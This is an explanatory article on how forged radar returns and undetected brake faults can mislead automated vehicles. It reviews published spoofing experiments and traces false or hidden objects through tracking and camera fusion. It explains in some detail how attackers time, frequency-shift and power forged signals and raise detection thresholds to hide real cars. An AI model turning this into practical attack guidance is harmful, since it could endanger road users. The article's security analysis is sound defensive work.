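# Forged radar returns and hidden brake faults in automated vehicles: how each deceives the vehicle, and how to detect it

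## How a car measures distance by radar and controls its brakes

Automated driving functions steer, accelerate or brake a road vehicle without a command from the driver. They range from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when its software predicts a collision, to systems that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. All of them depend on the sensors measuring the road ahead correctly and the brakes carrying out the computer's commands. An ordinary defect or a deliberate attack can cause either to fail.

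Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway at night under automatic control. A roadside device sends a radio signal that makes the car's forward radar report a stationary vehicle 50 m ahead, although the lane is empty. The computer orders full braking, which should stop the car in 48 m on dry asphalt, at a deceleration of about 8 m/s². But one of the two hydraulic brake circuits lost its fluid some days earlier, and no warning lamp came on. The car reaches only half that deceleration and takes 96 m to stop, so it would have hit a real vehicle 50 m ahead.

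### Driver assistance, driverless systems and their radars

The consequences depend on who is driving. The industry grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. A person either drives or constantly watches the road while the car steers and controls its speed, and so has at least a chance of noticing that the lane is empty. From level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), which does all of the driving for sustained periods. At level 3, a person must still take over on request. A level 4 vehicle needs no human driver within set conditions, such as a particular city, and level 5 has no such limits. AEB is level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment, but it can brake as hard as systems at higher levels.

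Both groups use radar. In *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026) describe three layouts from their work at General Motors. The first has a single long-range radar at the front, which supports automatic emergency braking (AEB) and adaptive cruise control, which holds a gap to the car ahead. The second adds two radars at the rear corners to cover the blind zones during lane changes. The third has seven radars and, together with other sensors, supports more advanced automation. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in rain, fog and darkness, but cameras resolve direction much better. The United States, the European Union and Japan have adopted rules that make AEB standard equipment, and Longman and colleagues expect most vehicles to depend on radar in future.

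Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous operation with its sixth-generation system. The system has 13 cameras, four lidars (which measure distance by laser) and six radars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. Waymo describes them as one unified system in a statement published in CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026). Engineers call combining sensor data into a single picture "sensor fusion". Weißenberg's *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (2026) reports that Tesla instead relies on cameras alone, and that neither approach recognises unusual situations reliably. A car that drives by cameras alone is unaffected by forged radar signals but, like any other car, is still vulnerable to brake faults.

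### From a frequency sweep to a distance

Cars usually use frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar. It operates between 76 and 81 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 mm, and does not time a pulse as older radars do. *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors* (Iovescu and Rao, 2020), an introduction from the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains how FMCW radar works.

The radar transmits a wave whose frequency rises at a constant rate S, the sweep rate, for some tens of microseconds. Then it starts again from the bottom. The wave strikes an object at distance R and comes back after a delay of 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency, so the echo is lower than the outgoing wave by the sweep rate times the delay. A component called a mixer combines the two waves and produces a signal at exactly this difference, the beat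 frequency f. Since f = S·2R/c, the distance follows:

R = c·f/(2S)

A radar wave takes a third of a microsecond to reach an object 50 m away and return. If the sweep rises by 30 MHz per microsecond, it rises by 10 MHz in that time, so the beat frequency is 10 MHz. Several objects produce several beats at once, and a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, turns them into separate peaks, one for each distance. The smallest separation at which two objects still produce separate peaks is c/(2B), which depends only on the bandwidth B that the sweep covers. A 20-microsecond sweep at the rate above covers 600 MHz and separates objects 25 cm apart. Iovescu and Rao give a limit of 3.75 cm for a bandwidth of 4 GHz.

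The distance that a beat frequency represents depends on the radar's sweep rate. In the simulations of Longman and colleagues, short-range radars sweep at 27 to 33 MHz per microsecond and long-range ones at 9 to 11. A 10 MHz beat therefore represents 50 m in a short-range radar and about 150 m in a long-range one. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, put typical beats at a few hundred kilohertz for objects within 100 m, which implies a far slower sweep.

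The method is also very sensitive to timing errors. If a signal arrives one microsecond later than a true echo would, the computed distance is wrong by 150 m, because light travels 300 m in a microsecond and the formula halves that for the return trip. *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate* (Kingery, 2024), an article from Duke University, gives this error as the length of a football field, which is somewhat low. An error of one nanosecond shifts an object by 15 cm, so placing a false object at a chosen distance requires roughly that precision.

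### Speed and direction

Distance comes from a single sweep, but speed needs at least two. A car closing at 10 m/s moves only a quarter of a millimetre in the 25 microseconds between one sweep and the next. That changes the beat frequency by about 50 Hz, far too little to see in a signal of 10 MHz. The phase of the beat, its position within the wave cycle, is much more sensitive, because a quarter of a millimetre is a sizeable part of a 4 mm wavelength. In this case the phase turns by about 46 degrees. With λ for the wavelength, T for the time between sweeps and Δφ for the change of phase in radians, the speed is

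v = λ·Δφ/(4π·T)

The radar measures speed only along the line between itself and the object, so a vehicle crossing at right angles shows almost none. For the values here, the highest speed it can measure unambiguously is about 39 m/s, or 140 km/h, because a phase change of more than half a turn looks the same as a smaller one in the opposite direction. To separate objects at the same distance but different speeds, the radar sends a series of sweeps, called a frame, and applies a second Fourier transform across it. A frame of 256 sweeps separates speeds about 0.3 m/s apart.

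A radar finds an object's direction by comparing the phase of its echo at neighbouring antennas. An echo from straight ahead reaches two antennas at the same moment, but one arriving at an angle θ travels slightly further to one of them, which produces a phase difference Δφ. For antennas a distance l apart and a wavelength λ, θ = arcsin(λ·Δφ/(2π·l)). With a spacing of half a wavelength, an object 10 degrees off the axis produces a phase difference of about 31 degrees. Accuracy is best straight ahead and falls off towards the sides. Newer radars also measure height, using vertically stacked antennas. *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation* (2026) points out that the limits here also depend on the antenna spacing, not on the sweep.

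A detector then picks out the peaks that rise above the background noise. The radars that Longman and colleagues model repeat this procedure 25 to 30 times a second, and software called a tracker links detections from successive frames into objects with a position and a speed. These steps use only frequency, phase and signal strength, none of which identifies the transmitter. A basic radar therefore cannot verify that a wave with the right timing originated at its own antenna.

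### Interference, jamming, forged returns and ghosts

Accidental interference happens when a radar picks up the sweep of another car's radar. The two sweep rates usually differ, so the mixer produces a beat that rises or falls in frequency instead of staying steady. The Fourier transform then spreads the beat's energy across many distances as extra noise, which hides weak objects. The interference is more concentrated when the two waveforms are more alike, and if their sweep rates match, it can form a peak like that of a real object. Longman and colleagues exposed radars to as many as 30 others, in a shielded chamber and outdoors, and used the measurements to confirm a traffic simulation. With 49 vehicles on a six-lane road, the simulated radars detected their targets more than 95% of the time. In denser traffic with many radars per car and no countermeasures, the rate dropped below 20%.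 The medium-density road was worse than the crowded one because vehicles in heavy traffic block one another's signals. On the crowded road, only 23 of 334 vehicles had a clear line to the test car, compared with 33 of 143 on the medium-density road.

An attacker can deliberately cause a similar effect by jamming the radar, transmitting strong noise in its frequency band until the receiver can no longer measure anything. In *mmSpoof*, Vennam, Jain and colleagues regard jamming as easy to detect because the radar visibly stops working. The car still loses a sensor, but its computer can register the loss and slow down or hand over control.

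A forged return is a radio signal that someone else has made or altered and that the radar processes as an echo of its own transmission. It does not overload the receiver and need not raise the noise level. The radar still measures correctly, but the signal it measures is false. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes drowning out legitimate signals from constructing fake ones. According to Kingery's account, Duke engineers made a phantom car appear on real radars in cars at road speed.

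Ordinary ghosts arise when the radar's own wave bounces off a guardrail or a wall on its way to or from a real vehicle. The detour makes that vehicle appear in a second, wrong place. A direct echo returns from the direction in which the wave went out, but a wave that takes the detour only one way leaves in one direction and returns from another. In the simulations in *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar* (Kweon and Monga, 2026), a radar that estimates both angles can identify some of these ghosts.

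A ghost object is anything the radar reports that is not there, whatever the cause. Reflections create ghosts, interference occasionally does, and an attacker may forge a return to create one. A ghost in a vehicle's log therefore does not prove an attack. An attack may also leave no ghosts, because a forged return can instead shift the apparent position of a real vehicle or hide it.

### From the brake command to the wheel

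In a conventional car, the driver brakes by pressing a pedal, which pushes a rod. The brake booster multiplies the force, traditionally with vacuum from the engine or a pump, and a piston in the master cylinder pressurises the brake fluid. Most cars divide the fluid lines into two circuits, so that one still works if the other leaks. The fluid passes through the modulator, a block of valves with a pump, on its way to the wheels. At each wheel, the pressure clamps pads against a disc or presses shoes against a drum, and the tyre transfers the braking force to the road, up to the limit of its grip.

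A command from AEB or an ADS enters the brake system further along, as an electronic request to the brake control module, the computer that operates the modulator. The module compares the request with the driver's pedal input and any other requests, then runs the pump or an electrically driven booster to build pressure without the driver pressing the pedal. A fault in that pump can disable automatic braking while the pedal still works normally, so trying the brakes by foot does not test the route the computer uses.

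The same module also runs the anti-lock function. When a wheel slows much faster than the car and is about to lock, the module holds, releases and reapplies the brake pressure at that wheel in quick cycles. The function does not normally add braking, but because it can release pressure, a false wheel-speed value can lengthen the stopping distance of a car whose hydraulics are sound.

In the brake-by-wire system that Bosch drove 3,300 km to the Arctic Circle, electrical signal lines completely replace the mechanical connection between pedal and brakes. Bosch expected production cars from an Asian maker to have it in early 2026. According to Jalopnik's *Brake-By-Wire Sounds New-Fangled, But It's Been Around For 25 Years*, the design still uses fluid to clamp the pads and has two electrical channels, either of which can brake all four wheels. Mercedes adopted an earlier Bosch system in 2002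 but dropped it after two large recalls. ZF combines hydraulic control with electric rear brakes, for which it announced a first major order in January 2025. Brembo has removed the fluid entirely. It told Hurd (2026), in *The First Modern Car Without Hydraulic Brakes Is Headed to Production*, that series production had begun for a manufacturer it would not name.

### Brake sensors and the in-vehicle network

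The sensors along this chain measure different stages of it, and each has a blind spot.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal position | How far the driver has pressed the pedal | Whether any pressure follows |
| Brake pressure | Fluid pressure at one or more points | Worn or contaminated pads |
| Fluid level | The level in the reservoir | A leak that has not yet lowered the level far enough |
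| Wheel speed | The rotation of each wheel | The true speed of the car while the wheels slip |
| Acceleration | The change in the car's own motion | The cause of weak braking; a slope also distorts the reading |

Some of these sensors have their own wires to the brake control module, which shares their values with the rest of the car over the in-vehicle network. The most common kind of network is the controller area network (CAN), a pair of wires to which many computers connect. A classic CAN message contains a label for the content (such as vehicle speed), up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. Every computer on the wires can read it. The computers use the checksum to detect transmission errors, but they can't use it to verify who sent the message. Unless the manufacturer has added cryptographic authentication, the receiving computers accept a false value as genuine if it has the right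 label. Engineers call this false data injection.

The same network usually carries the command for the telltale, the dashboard lamp or symbol that shows a particular fault. Regulations specify which brake faults must light it.

### A fault, its detection and its report

A fault is a condition of the car, such as a leaking hose or a pump that no longer builds pressure, whether or not any computer has registered it. The US brake standard in the Code of Federal Regulations uses the term "functional failure" for a component failure that leaves the system "totally or partially inoperative" but structurally intact. A glance under the car will not reveal this kind of failure.

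Detection means that a diagnostic routine has recognised the fault and, usually, stored a trouble code. A pump that runs only in emergencies can fail months before any routine tests it. Reporting means that the information has reached someone or something able to act on it. Reporting can fail even after detection succeeds if the lamp is defective, the message is lost on the network, or the designers provided a trouble code for the workshop but no warning light for the driver. A hidden brake fault is a loss of braking ability that stays unknown to the vehicle or its driver, by accident or by design. A failure of either detection or reporting is enough to keep it hidden.

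Drivers of conventional cars can also feel some brake faults, because a leak or air in the fluid makes the pedal soft. A by-wire pedal isn't connected to the fluid, so the driver depends on the electronics for a warning. A driverless car has no driver to see a warning light, so the warning has to go to the ADS instead.

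## Working out what a forged return can make the radar report

A forged return can make the radar report an object that does not exist, miss a real one, or report a real one at the wrong distance, speed or direction. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) calls these false positive, false negative and translation attacks. A false positive can make a car brake on an empty road, and a false negative can leave it driving towards an obstacle.

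An attacker can add an object by sending a signal that resembles an echo. Removing an object is less direct, because the true echo still reaches the radar and the attacker has to make the detector reject it. The background signal changes with rain, guardrails and traffic, so a car radar sets the threshold for each candidate peak from an estimate of the background around it. Engineers call this constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detection. Adding enough clutter around a real vehicle's position raises the threshold above the vehicle's echo. Jamming also raises the threshold, but it does so by adding noise across the whole picture. The clutter that Hunt and colleagues describe covers a small patch and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

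An attacker can make the radar report an object in the wrong place by removing the object from the report and adding a false one elsewhere at the same time. This is simpler when the object is a vehicle carrying the transmitter, because the forged return can drown out the vehicle's real echo. The radar then reports the vehicle only at the false position.

### From a changed wave to a false position

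Because FMCW radar computes distance from the beat frequency, an attacker can falsify the distance by changing either the arrival time of the returning wave or its frequency. Each nanosecond of delay adds 15 cm to the reported distance. A frequency shift Δf changes the distance by c·Δf/(2S), where S is the sweep rate. In a radar that sweeps at 30 MHz per microsecond, a 1 MHz shift changes the reported distance by 5 m. Raising the frequency of the returning wave reduces the beat frequency and makes the object appear nearer, while lowering it makes the object appear farther away.

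A device that waits to detect a radar sweep before sending a signal back always adds delay, so its phantom appears behind the device. *Who Is in Control?* (Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) puts the time needed to recognise a sweep at one to three microseconds, which adds 150 to 450 m to the phantom's apparent distance. To make the phantom appear nearer, the device must either predict when a later sweep will start, as Komissarov and Wool did, or shift the frequency of the signal it sends back, as Vennam and colleagues did.

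The radar calculates speed from the phase change between sweeps, so a forged return whose phase changes by the right amount gives a false speed reading even if nothing is moving. Distance is a separate measurement, and a forger who sets only one of the two can produce an object whose distance shrinks while its measured speed is zero. A frequency shift makes this mismatch harder to avoid because it also changes the phase between sweeps. According to Vennam and colleagues, every change of distance in an earlier reflecting device caused a random change of speed. Their own device controls the two independently.

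Direction is the hardest of the three to falsify. For a single transmitter, the phase difference between the radar's antennas depends on the transmitter's position. Delaying the signal or shifting its frequency affects all the antennas alike, so the phantom stays in the attacker's direction. At 50 m, a 3.5 m lane width corresponds to 4 degrees. An attacker in the next lane can therefore make a phantom appear nearer or farther, but needs a second source to put it directly in front of the victim. When two sources transmit from different directions and their signals fall into the same distance and speed cell, the radar may compute a single direction between them.

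### Why a forged return can be stronger than an echo

A radar signal spreads out on its way to an object, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's power at the radar falls with the fourth power of the distance (Ordean and Garcia, 2022, *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*). A forged signal travels only from the attacker to the radar, so its power falls with the square of the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the echo's power to a sixteenth and the forged signal's power to a quarter.

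The standard equations for radar and radio links show how large the difference is. Suppose a transmitter sits on the vehicle ahead and radiates as strongly towards the radar as the radar does towards it. At distance d, the forged signal exceeds the vehicle's echo by a factor of

4π·d²/σ

where σ is the radar cross-section, the area that describes how strongly an object reflects. In their simulations, Hunt and colleagues used an average of 15 decibels relative to one square metre for a mid-sized car, or about 32 m². The factor is then about 250 at 25 m, 1,000 at 50 m and 4,000 at 100 m. Put the other way round, a device 50 m ahead could match the car's echo with a thousandth of the radar's own radiated power.

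This advantage applies only while the two antennas point at each other, and it does not guarantee success. In the simulated removal attacks of Hunt and colleagues, the attacker was 75 m from the radar, and detection of real targets dropped steeply at about 25 m, where the target's echo and the attacker's signal were roughly equal. Nearer targets still had the stronger echo. Too much power is also a problem. Ordean and Garcia got their best results at the low end of the power range they tried, because a strong signal also raised the noise that the radar measured. The car can also check whether a phantom's strength fits its apparent distance.

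### What forging demands on a moving road

The attacker's signal has to arrive within a very short time slot. In a typical case that Ordean and Garcia calculate, the radar transmits and listens for just over 1% of the time, and a signal that arrives outside that period has no effect. Within it, a difference of a few nanoseconds changes where the phantom appears. Clock drift makes this timing harder to maintain, and Ordean and Garcia found that the internal clocks of even two identical radars ran at slightly different rates. With vehicles, the distance between attacker and victim also changes constantly, and the signal's travel time changes with it.

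A signal the attacker generates must also match the radar's sweep rate, or the phantom spreads out into noise. The early studies assumed that the attacker already knew the radar's settings. Chauhan (2014), in *A Platform for False Data Injection in Frequency Modulated Continuous Wave Radar*, justified this by arguing that few companies make these radars and that all cars of one model probably carry the same unit. The assumption is reasonable for an attack on a chosen model but less so for an attack on passing traffic. The systems built by Vennam et al. and Hunt et al. don't need it, because they estimate the settings from the radar's own transmissions.

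The transmitter's position limits how long it can deceive the radar. The roadside transmitter of Sun and colleagues worked reliably up to 26 m from the car and within about 10 degrees of the radar's axis. If such a device stands 3 m to the side of the radar's path, it meets both conditions only while the car is between 26 m and 17 m away. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about two-thirds of a second. A stronger transmitter would work from farther away, as Sun and colleagues note, but it would still drop out of the radar's view as the car approached. An attacker who drives directly ahead of the victim avoids this problem, and several of the studies assume that position.

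The phantom must also move as a real object would. A car travelling at 100 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle at 28 m/s. A radar that produces 25 to 30 frames a second should measure the vehicle as roughly 1 m closer in each frame, and the phase measurement should give the same 28 m/s. An attacker who generates the signal needs to know the victim's position and speed to imitate this motion. It is easier to imitate with a device that sends back an altered copy of the radar's own wave, because the copy already carries the true relative motion and the device only adds an offset.

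### Cables and a parked Tesla, 2014 to 2016

Chauhan's master's thesis at Utah State University tried to make an object appear nearer to a radar than it was. The radar was built from programmable radios and connected to the attacking device by cables 31 m and 121 m long, so no signals travelled through the air. Chauhan reported that the attack could reduce the apparent distance by arbitrary amounts with a very high probability of success. The radar ran at 500 MHz, less than a hundredth of the frequency of a car radar, and could only separate objects 15 m apart. The cabled setup also assumed that the attacker's vehicle absorbs or deflects the radar's wave, leaving no true echo to compete with the forged one, which is a demanding assumption. The thesis showed that the attack's arithmetic works on real electronics, but it did not test aim, motion or background reflections.

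Two years later, Yan, Xu and Liu presented *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* at the DEF CON security conference. They placed their equipment 2 to 3 m in front of a stationary Tesla Model S, close enough for the dashboard to show the equipment as a vehicle ahead. When they jammed the radar, the displayed vehicle disappeared at once, and it came back when they stopped. This happened every time, whether Tesla's driver assistance was on or off.

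Their forged returns were far less successful than their jamming. Adjusting the signal back and forth happened to make the displayed distance change periodically, but they could not choose the distance. They attributed this to the radar being active for only a small share of the time. The experiment is still important because it used an unmodified 76 to 77 GHz radar in a production car. At parking distance, jamming reliably removed the detected object and forging disturbed the distance reading. Because the car dates from 2016, these results are weak evidence about the radars and software in current cars.

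### Phantom stops and driving scenarios, 2021 and 2022

Komissarov and Wool forged a radar's distance and speed readings together to make the reported motion plausible. Earlier researchers had falsified the distance reading over a wired link but left the speed reading alone, and a radar that compares the two could have caught the mismatch. In one of Komissarov and Wool's scenarios, a vehicle 60 m ahead appeared to brake at 10 m/s² until the distance reached zero, about 3.5 seconds later. These figures are consistent, since an object that gains closing speed at that rate covers 60 m in just under 3.5 seconds. In a second scenario, the vehicle ahead appeared to accelerate away. They ran each scenario 15 times.

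Their radar operated at 1 GHz and, like Chauhan's, received the attack through cables, here 15 m long. A fixed delay simulated the 60 m, and the true relative speed was always zero. The attacker also knew the radar's settings. The experiment therefore shows that one transmitter can produce a consistent false emergency stop, but it did not test an attack from one moving car on another.

Sun and colleagues, who published in the same year, tested in conditions much closer to real driving. They attacked a 60 GHz radar on the roof of a Lincoln MKZ, a test car at the University at Buffalo. From the roadside, they made the radar report obstacles at chosen distances such as 13, 27 and 40 m. With random noise, they shifted the measured direction of a real obstacle by up to 5 degrees, but they could not control which way. With two coordinated transmitters, they could choose the direction. In one scenario,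 they made an obstacle 40 m ahead appear 6 degrees to the side, a shift of about 4 m, which is enough to make it appear in the next lane.

The researchers built five driving scenarios from these effects and passed the radar's detections to Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving program, which then chose to wait, brake or change lane. The paper describes cars at 30 mph and 50 km/h and mentions fatal consequences, but for safety the team drove at about 10 mph (16 km/h) in an open car park, and a human driver carried out each of the software's decisions. The tests therefore show that forged radar returns can change a driving program's plan, but not that they can make an automated car brake or crash. The attackers also knew the type of radar beforehand.

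Komissarov and Wool also objected that Sun and colleagues imitated speed only by changing the distance from frame to frame, which the radar's own speed measurement would contradict. Sun and colleagues do describe how to falsify speed through phase. But in their driving scenarios they describe the approaching phantoms in terms of decreasing distance, so the objection is fair for those scenarios.

Ordean and Garcia then tested the 77 GHz band over the air. They set two radars of the same type facing each other, 4 m apart, one as victim and one as attacker. The attacker used the same sweep as the victim but did not synchronise with it. The victim reported several phantoms at different angles, which moved slowly towards it. Reflections from the room created further phantoms that Ordean and Garcia did not control.

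The paper gives the phantoms' speed as 0.016 m/s, or about 0.5 km/h, but 0.016 m/s is only about 0.06 km/h. Both speeds are far slower than traffic, so the phantoms resembled creeping objects rather than vehicles.

Ordean and Garcia also hid real objects from the radar by adding noise, and their success depended on how the radar estimated the background level. A detector that averages the neighbouring values lost every real object, while one that sorts the values and picks one of them still found a corner reflector, a metal shape that returns radar waves unusually well. Most of the paper's evidence comes from stationary equipment that the researchers had positioned themselves, within a measuring range of 6 m. The experiments show that the frequency band itself gives no protection, but they don't test the difficulties of attacking a radar in moving traffic.

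### Altered reflections and passive objects, 2023

All the forged signals so far came from active forging, in which the attacker generates and transmits a new signal. Passive forging needs no transmitter because it changes how an object reflects the radar's own wave. The reflection automatically has the right sweep and timing, but the attacker gives up most of the control. Hunt and colleagues describe earlier work with patches placed in the surroundings. Each patch had to suit one goal, one radar configuration and one location, and could not change the phantom's position during the attack.

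*TileMask* (2023) applied the passive approach to automotive radar, using a few objects fixed to a vehicle to mislead the neural network that detects vehicles in the radar data. The radar measures real reflections correctly but the software misinterprets them, unlike in an attack that places a phantom at a chosen distance. Passive objects also lack the one-way power advantage, because the radar's signal must travel to them and back.

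Vennam and colleagues' device combines features of both. It receives the radar's wave, shifts its frequency, amplifies it and sends it back, so it needs power and electronics but no synchronisation with the radar. It produces a single phantom, whereas earlier devices that altered reflections more crudely produced a row of evenly spaced phantoms, which a radar could easily recognise as artificial.

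Vennam and colleagues tested the device outdoors against a commercial 24 GHz radar, first with both stationary and then with the radar on a moving car and the device on a tripod. In the moving test, they added 30 m to the distance and 2 m/s to the speed, while a lidar recorded the true values. Over more than 400 measurements, the median error was about 1.8% for distance (about half a metre at 30 m) and 2.7% for speed. The largest distance error was about 7%. The device worked over more than 100 m.

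The paper presents the same figures as success rates of 98% and 97%. They measure how accurate the false readings were, and treating them as the share of attempts that worked would overestimate the attack. The device also did not change the reported direction, so a vehicle 30 degrees to the side still appeared there. The team did not test 77 GHz, the band most car radars use. Vennam and colleagues expect that a second radar in another band would not report the phantom, and that high-resolution imaging radars could reveal that no real vehicle was there.

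### An attack without prior knowledge of the radar

Hunt and colleagues attempted all three effects against a radar whose settings the attacker did not know. Their strongest results come from simulations at 77 GHz. They tried to place phantoms in 100 scenarios, attacking five frames in each, and more than 90% of the frames produced an accurate phantom. Nine out of ten of those phantoms were within 1.28 m of the intended distance, but a few missed by much more and raised the mean error to 4.3 m for a short-range radar.

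For the physical tests, Hunt and colleagues built both the radar and the attacking device from programmable radios at 1.5 GHz. This radar could only separate objects at least about 6 m apart, compared with a few centimetres for the best automotive units. Over 100 trials, the phantoms differed from their intended distance and speed by an average of 7.5 m and 1.4 m/s. The distance error was slightly smaller than a simulation of the same equipment had predicted, which gives some support to the 77 GHz simulations. The speed error was larger than predicted, which they attribute to unstable phase in their hardware.

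They then tested real vehicles. In the first test, a stationary radar tracked a car driving away at 9 m/s. The car was about 50 m away when the attack began, and it disappeared from the radar's output. In the second, the radar showed the departing car coming closer. In the last test, the attacker drove at 13 m/s (about 47 km/h) and the victim at 4.5 m/s (about 16 km/h). The attacker's car was pulling away, but the victim's radar showed it approaching from 100 m at 12 m/s. The radar showed the car's true position again once the attack ended.

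Kingery's university article describes phantom cars on real radars at road speed, which therefore needs qualifying. The test used real, moving cars, but the radar was a laboratory unit operating at about a fiftieth of the usual frequency, and its data was processed afterwards instead of being used to control a vehicle. Hunt and colleagues expect the attack to work at 77 GHz with better hardware, but they had not yet built such a version. Their attacker also had to be in the direction where the false object was to appear.

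Several of these papers claim to be the first of their kind, but the claims need qualifying. Hunt and colleagues write that no earlier work had removed or moved real objects on an FMCW radar, yet Sun and colleagues had displaced an obstacle in 2021, and Ordean and Garcia had removed some in 2022. Hunt and colleagues added the ability to produce all three effects without knowing the radar's settings in advance. Ordean and Garcia describe their attacks as the first truly wireless ones on automotive radars in the 76 to 78 GHz range. Yan and colleagues had disturbed the Tesla's readings over the air six years earlier, but Ordean and Garcia produced recognisable phantoms.

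### Work from 2025 and 2026

*GhostRadar* (2025) reports mean errors of 0.45 m in distance and 2.67 degrees in direction. The distance error is small compared with the length of a car, but the angular error matters more because it corresponds to a sideways shift of 2.3 m at a distance of 50 m, or about two-thirds of a lane. An object meant for the middle of the victim's lane could appear at its edge or in the next lane. These results come from simulation, so they do not include the clock drift and stray reflections that affected the physical tests.

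*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general forgery that uses a metasurface, a panel of many small reflectors whose behaviour a computer can switch. The panel reproduces the complete radio pattern of an event recorded earlier, such as a person walking, instead of falsifying distance or speed individually. All the measurements a sensor derives from that pattern therefore agree with each other, without the inconsistencies found in simpler attacks.

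The experiments were on indoor wireless sensing, which infers movement or breathing from changes in radio signals such as Wi-Fi. Kortz and colleagues deceived three published methods of measuring breathing. In another test, where the attacker had to rely on an eavesdropping antenna, a classifier identified 58% of the forged events as the intended activity, compared with 20% by chance.

None of this work tested car radar. Kortz and colleagues name autonomous vehicles as a future use of wireless sensing, and they consider their general model applicable to radar. But their attacker has access to the room, and the surroundings stay still during the attack. A car passing a panel at 50 km/h constantly changes its position relative to every reflector. The work makes consistency between measurements a weaker sign of authenticity in principle, but it does not show that the method would work on a road.

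### What has worked on moving vehicles

The active experiments on moving cars used radars at 60, 24 and 1.5 GHz. The active experiments at 76 to 77 GHz used stationary equipment a few metres apart. None combined a production 77 GHz radar, a car at normal road speed and a phantom at a chosen position. The separate results make such an attack plausible, but nobody has measured its success rate.

All of these were researchers' own tests, and none documents an attack on another person's vehicle on a public road. Such an attack may still have happened, since the cause of a ghost can't be determined from its appearance in a vehicle's log.

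| Setting | What the radar reported | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Moving car, 60 GHz | Sun and colleagues: obstacles added; a real one moved sideways | Car park at about 16 km/h; known radar; a driver carried out the software's decisions |
| Moving car, 24 GHz | Vennam and colleagues: false distance and speed | Attacking device stationary; direction unchanged |
| Two moving cars, 1.5 GHz | Hunt and colleagues: a real car moved | Laboratory-built radar; no control of a vehicle |
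| Parked production car, 76–77 GHz | Yan and colleagues: a displayed vehicle removed by jamming; its distance disturbed by forging | 2–3 m away; no control over the false distance |
| Stationary radars, 77 GHz | Ordean and Garcia: objects added and removed | 4 m apart; phantoms almost stationary |
| Cable connection, 500 MHz and 1 GHz | Chauhan: an object brought nearer; Komissarov and Wool: a false stop and a false acceleration | No transmission through the air |
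| Simulation | Hunt and colleagues: objects added and removed at 77 GHz; *GhostRadar*: false distance and direction | No physical test at these accuracies |
| Indoor wireless sensing | Kortz and colleagues: false movement and breathing | No car radar |
| Public road, another person's vehicle | No attack documented in these works | Undetected or unreported attacks remain possible |

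## Following a false object to the braking decision

A forged return changes what the radar reports, but several stages of software process that report before the car brakes or fails to brake. Those stages are designed to handle ordinary sensor errors, and they also stop some forged ones. Two example attacks target a car travelling at 100 km/h. In the first, a forged return creates a ghost 50 m ahead in an empty lane. In the second, forged clutter hides a real broken-down car from the radar.

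Both errors have to get through detection, tracking, matching with the camera, prediction and planning, although some systems combine the sensor data before tracking. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review in computer security), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced the sensor attacks from 121 papers through this kind of system. They left out end-to-end driving, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving commands, so their findings do not apply directly to cars that use it.

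### From a detection to a track

A forged return is usually strong enough for the detector to register it, unless its sweep rate differs from the radar's. The broken-down car stays hidden until its echo rises above the clutter, which happened at about 25 m in simulations by Hunt and colleagues. Detection at that distance would be too late here, because a car at 100 km/h covers 25 m in 0.9 seconds and needs 48 m to stop.

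The tracker then checks whether the object appears repeatedly. Suppose it confirms any object that appears in at least three of five successive frames, which take 0.2 seconds at 25 frames a second. If random stray peaks appear at one spot in a tenth of all frames, the tracker confirms a ghost in fewer than 1% of five-frame groups. A forged return that appears in half the frames passes half the time, and one that appears in 90% of them passes 99% of the time. The rule therefore rejects random ghosts much more reliably than persistent forged ones. A stricter rule would catch more forgeries, but at this speed the vehicle travels 5.6 m closer to a real obstacle during every extra 0.2 seconds of waiting.

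Hiding a car that the radar has already tracked is harder. Real echoes sometimes fade, so a tracker keeps tracking an object through some missed detections. If it deletes an object after ten misses in a row, an attack that suppresses 90% of detections has a 35% chance of suppressing any given ten in a row. At 50% suppression, the chance is 0.1%. This doesn't protect a car that the radar has never detected, because the attack only has to prevent the first confirmation.

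These frame counts are illustrative, but Zhang and colleagues reach the same ranking by expert judgement. In their scheme, a ghost can cause braking even if the attack fails in some frames, whereas a removal has to work in every frame. They also point out that a tracker can make an intermittent error worse by filling the gaps.

In one of their own experiments, they changed a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded driving data. The tracker dropped the car and started a new track for the supposed motorcycle. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the real car's predicted path disappeared. The false labels simulated a camera or lidar error, but the experiment shows how the effects of a brief error can continue after it ends, once a tracker has acted on it.

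### Matching with the camera

In clear daylight, the camera shows an empty lane where the radar reports the ghost. Software that accepts a radar object only if the camera also shows one will discard it. The ghost can still cause braking if the software lets the radar trigger braking alone, or if fog, glare or darkness prevents the camera from showing clearly whether the lane is empty. The camera still shows the broken-down car, and the vehicle brakes for it if the software accepts a camera detection alone. The vehicle doesn't brake if the software waits for the radar to confirm, or if the camera misses the car as well.

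Zhang and colleagues mapped each type of attack, noting the conditions under which an error passes from one stage to the next. For forged radar returns, the maps for ghosts and removals both include the condition "radar-only" at this point. According to their analysis, the published attacks lead to braking or a collision only in a car that detects objects by radar alone.

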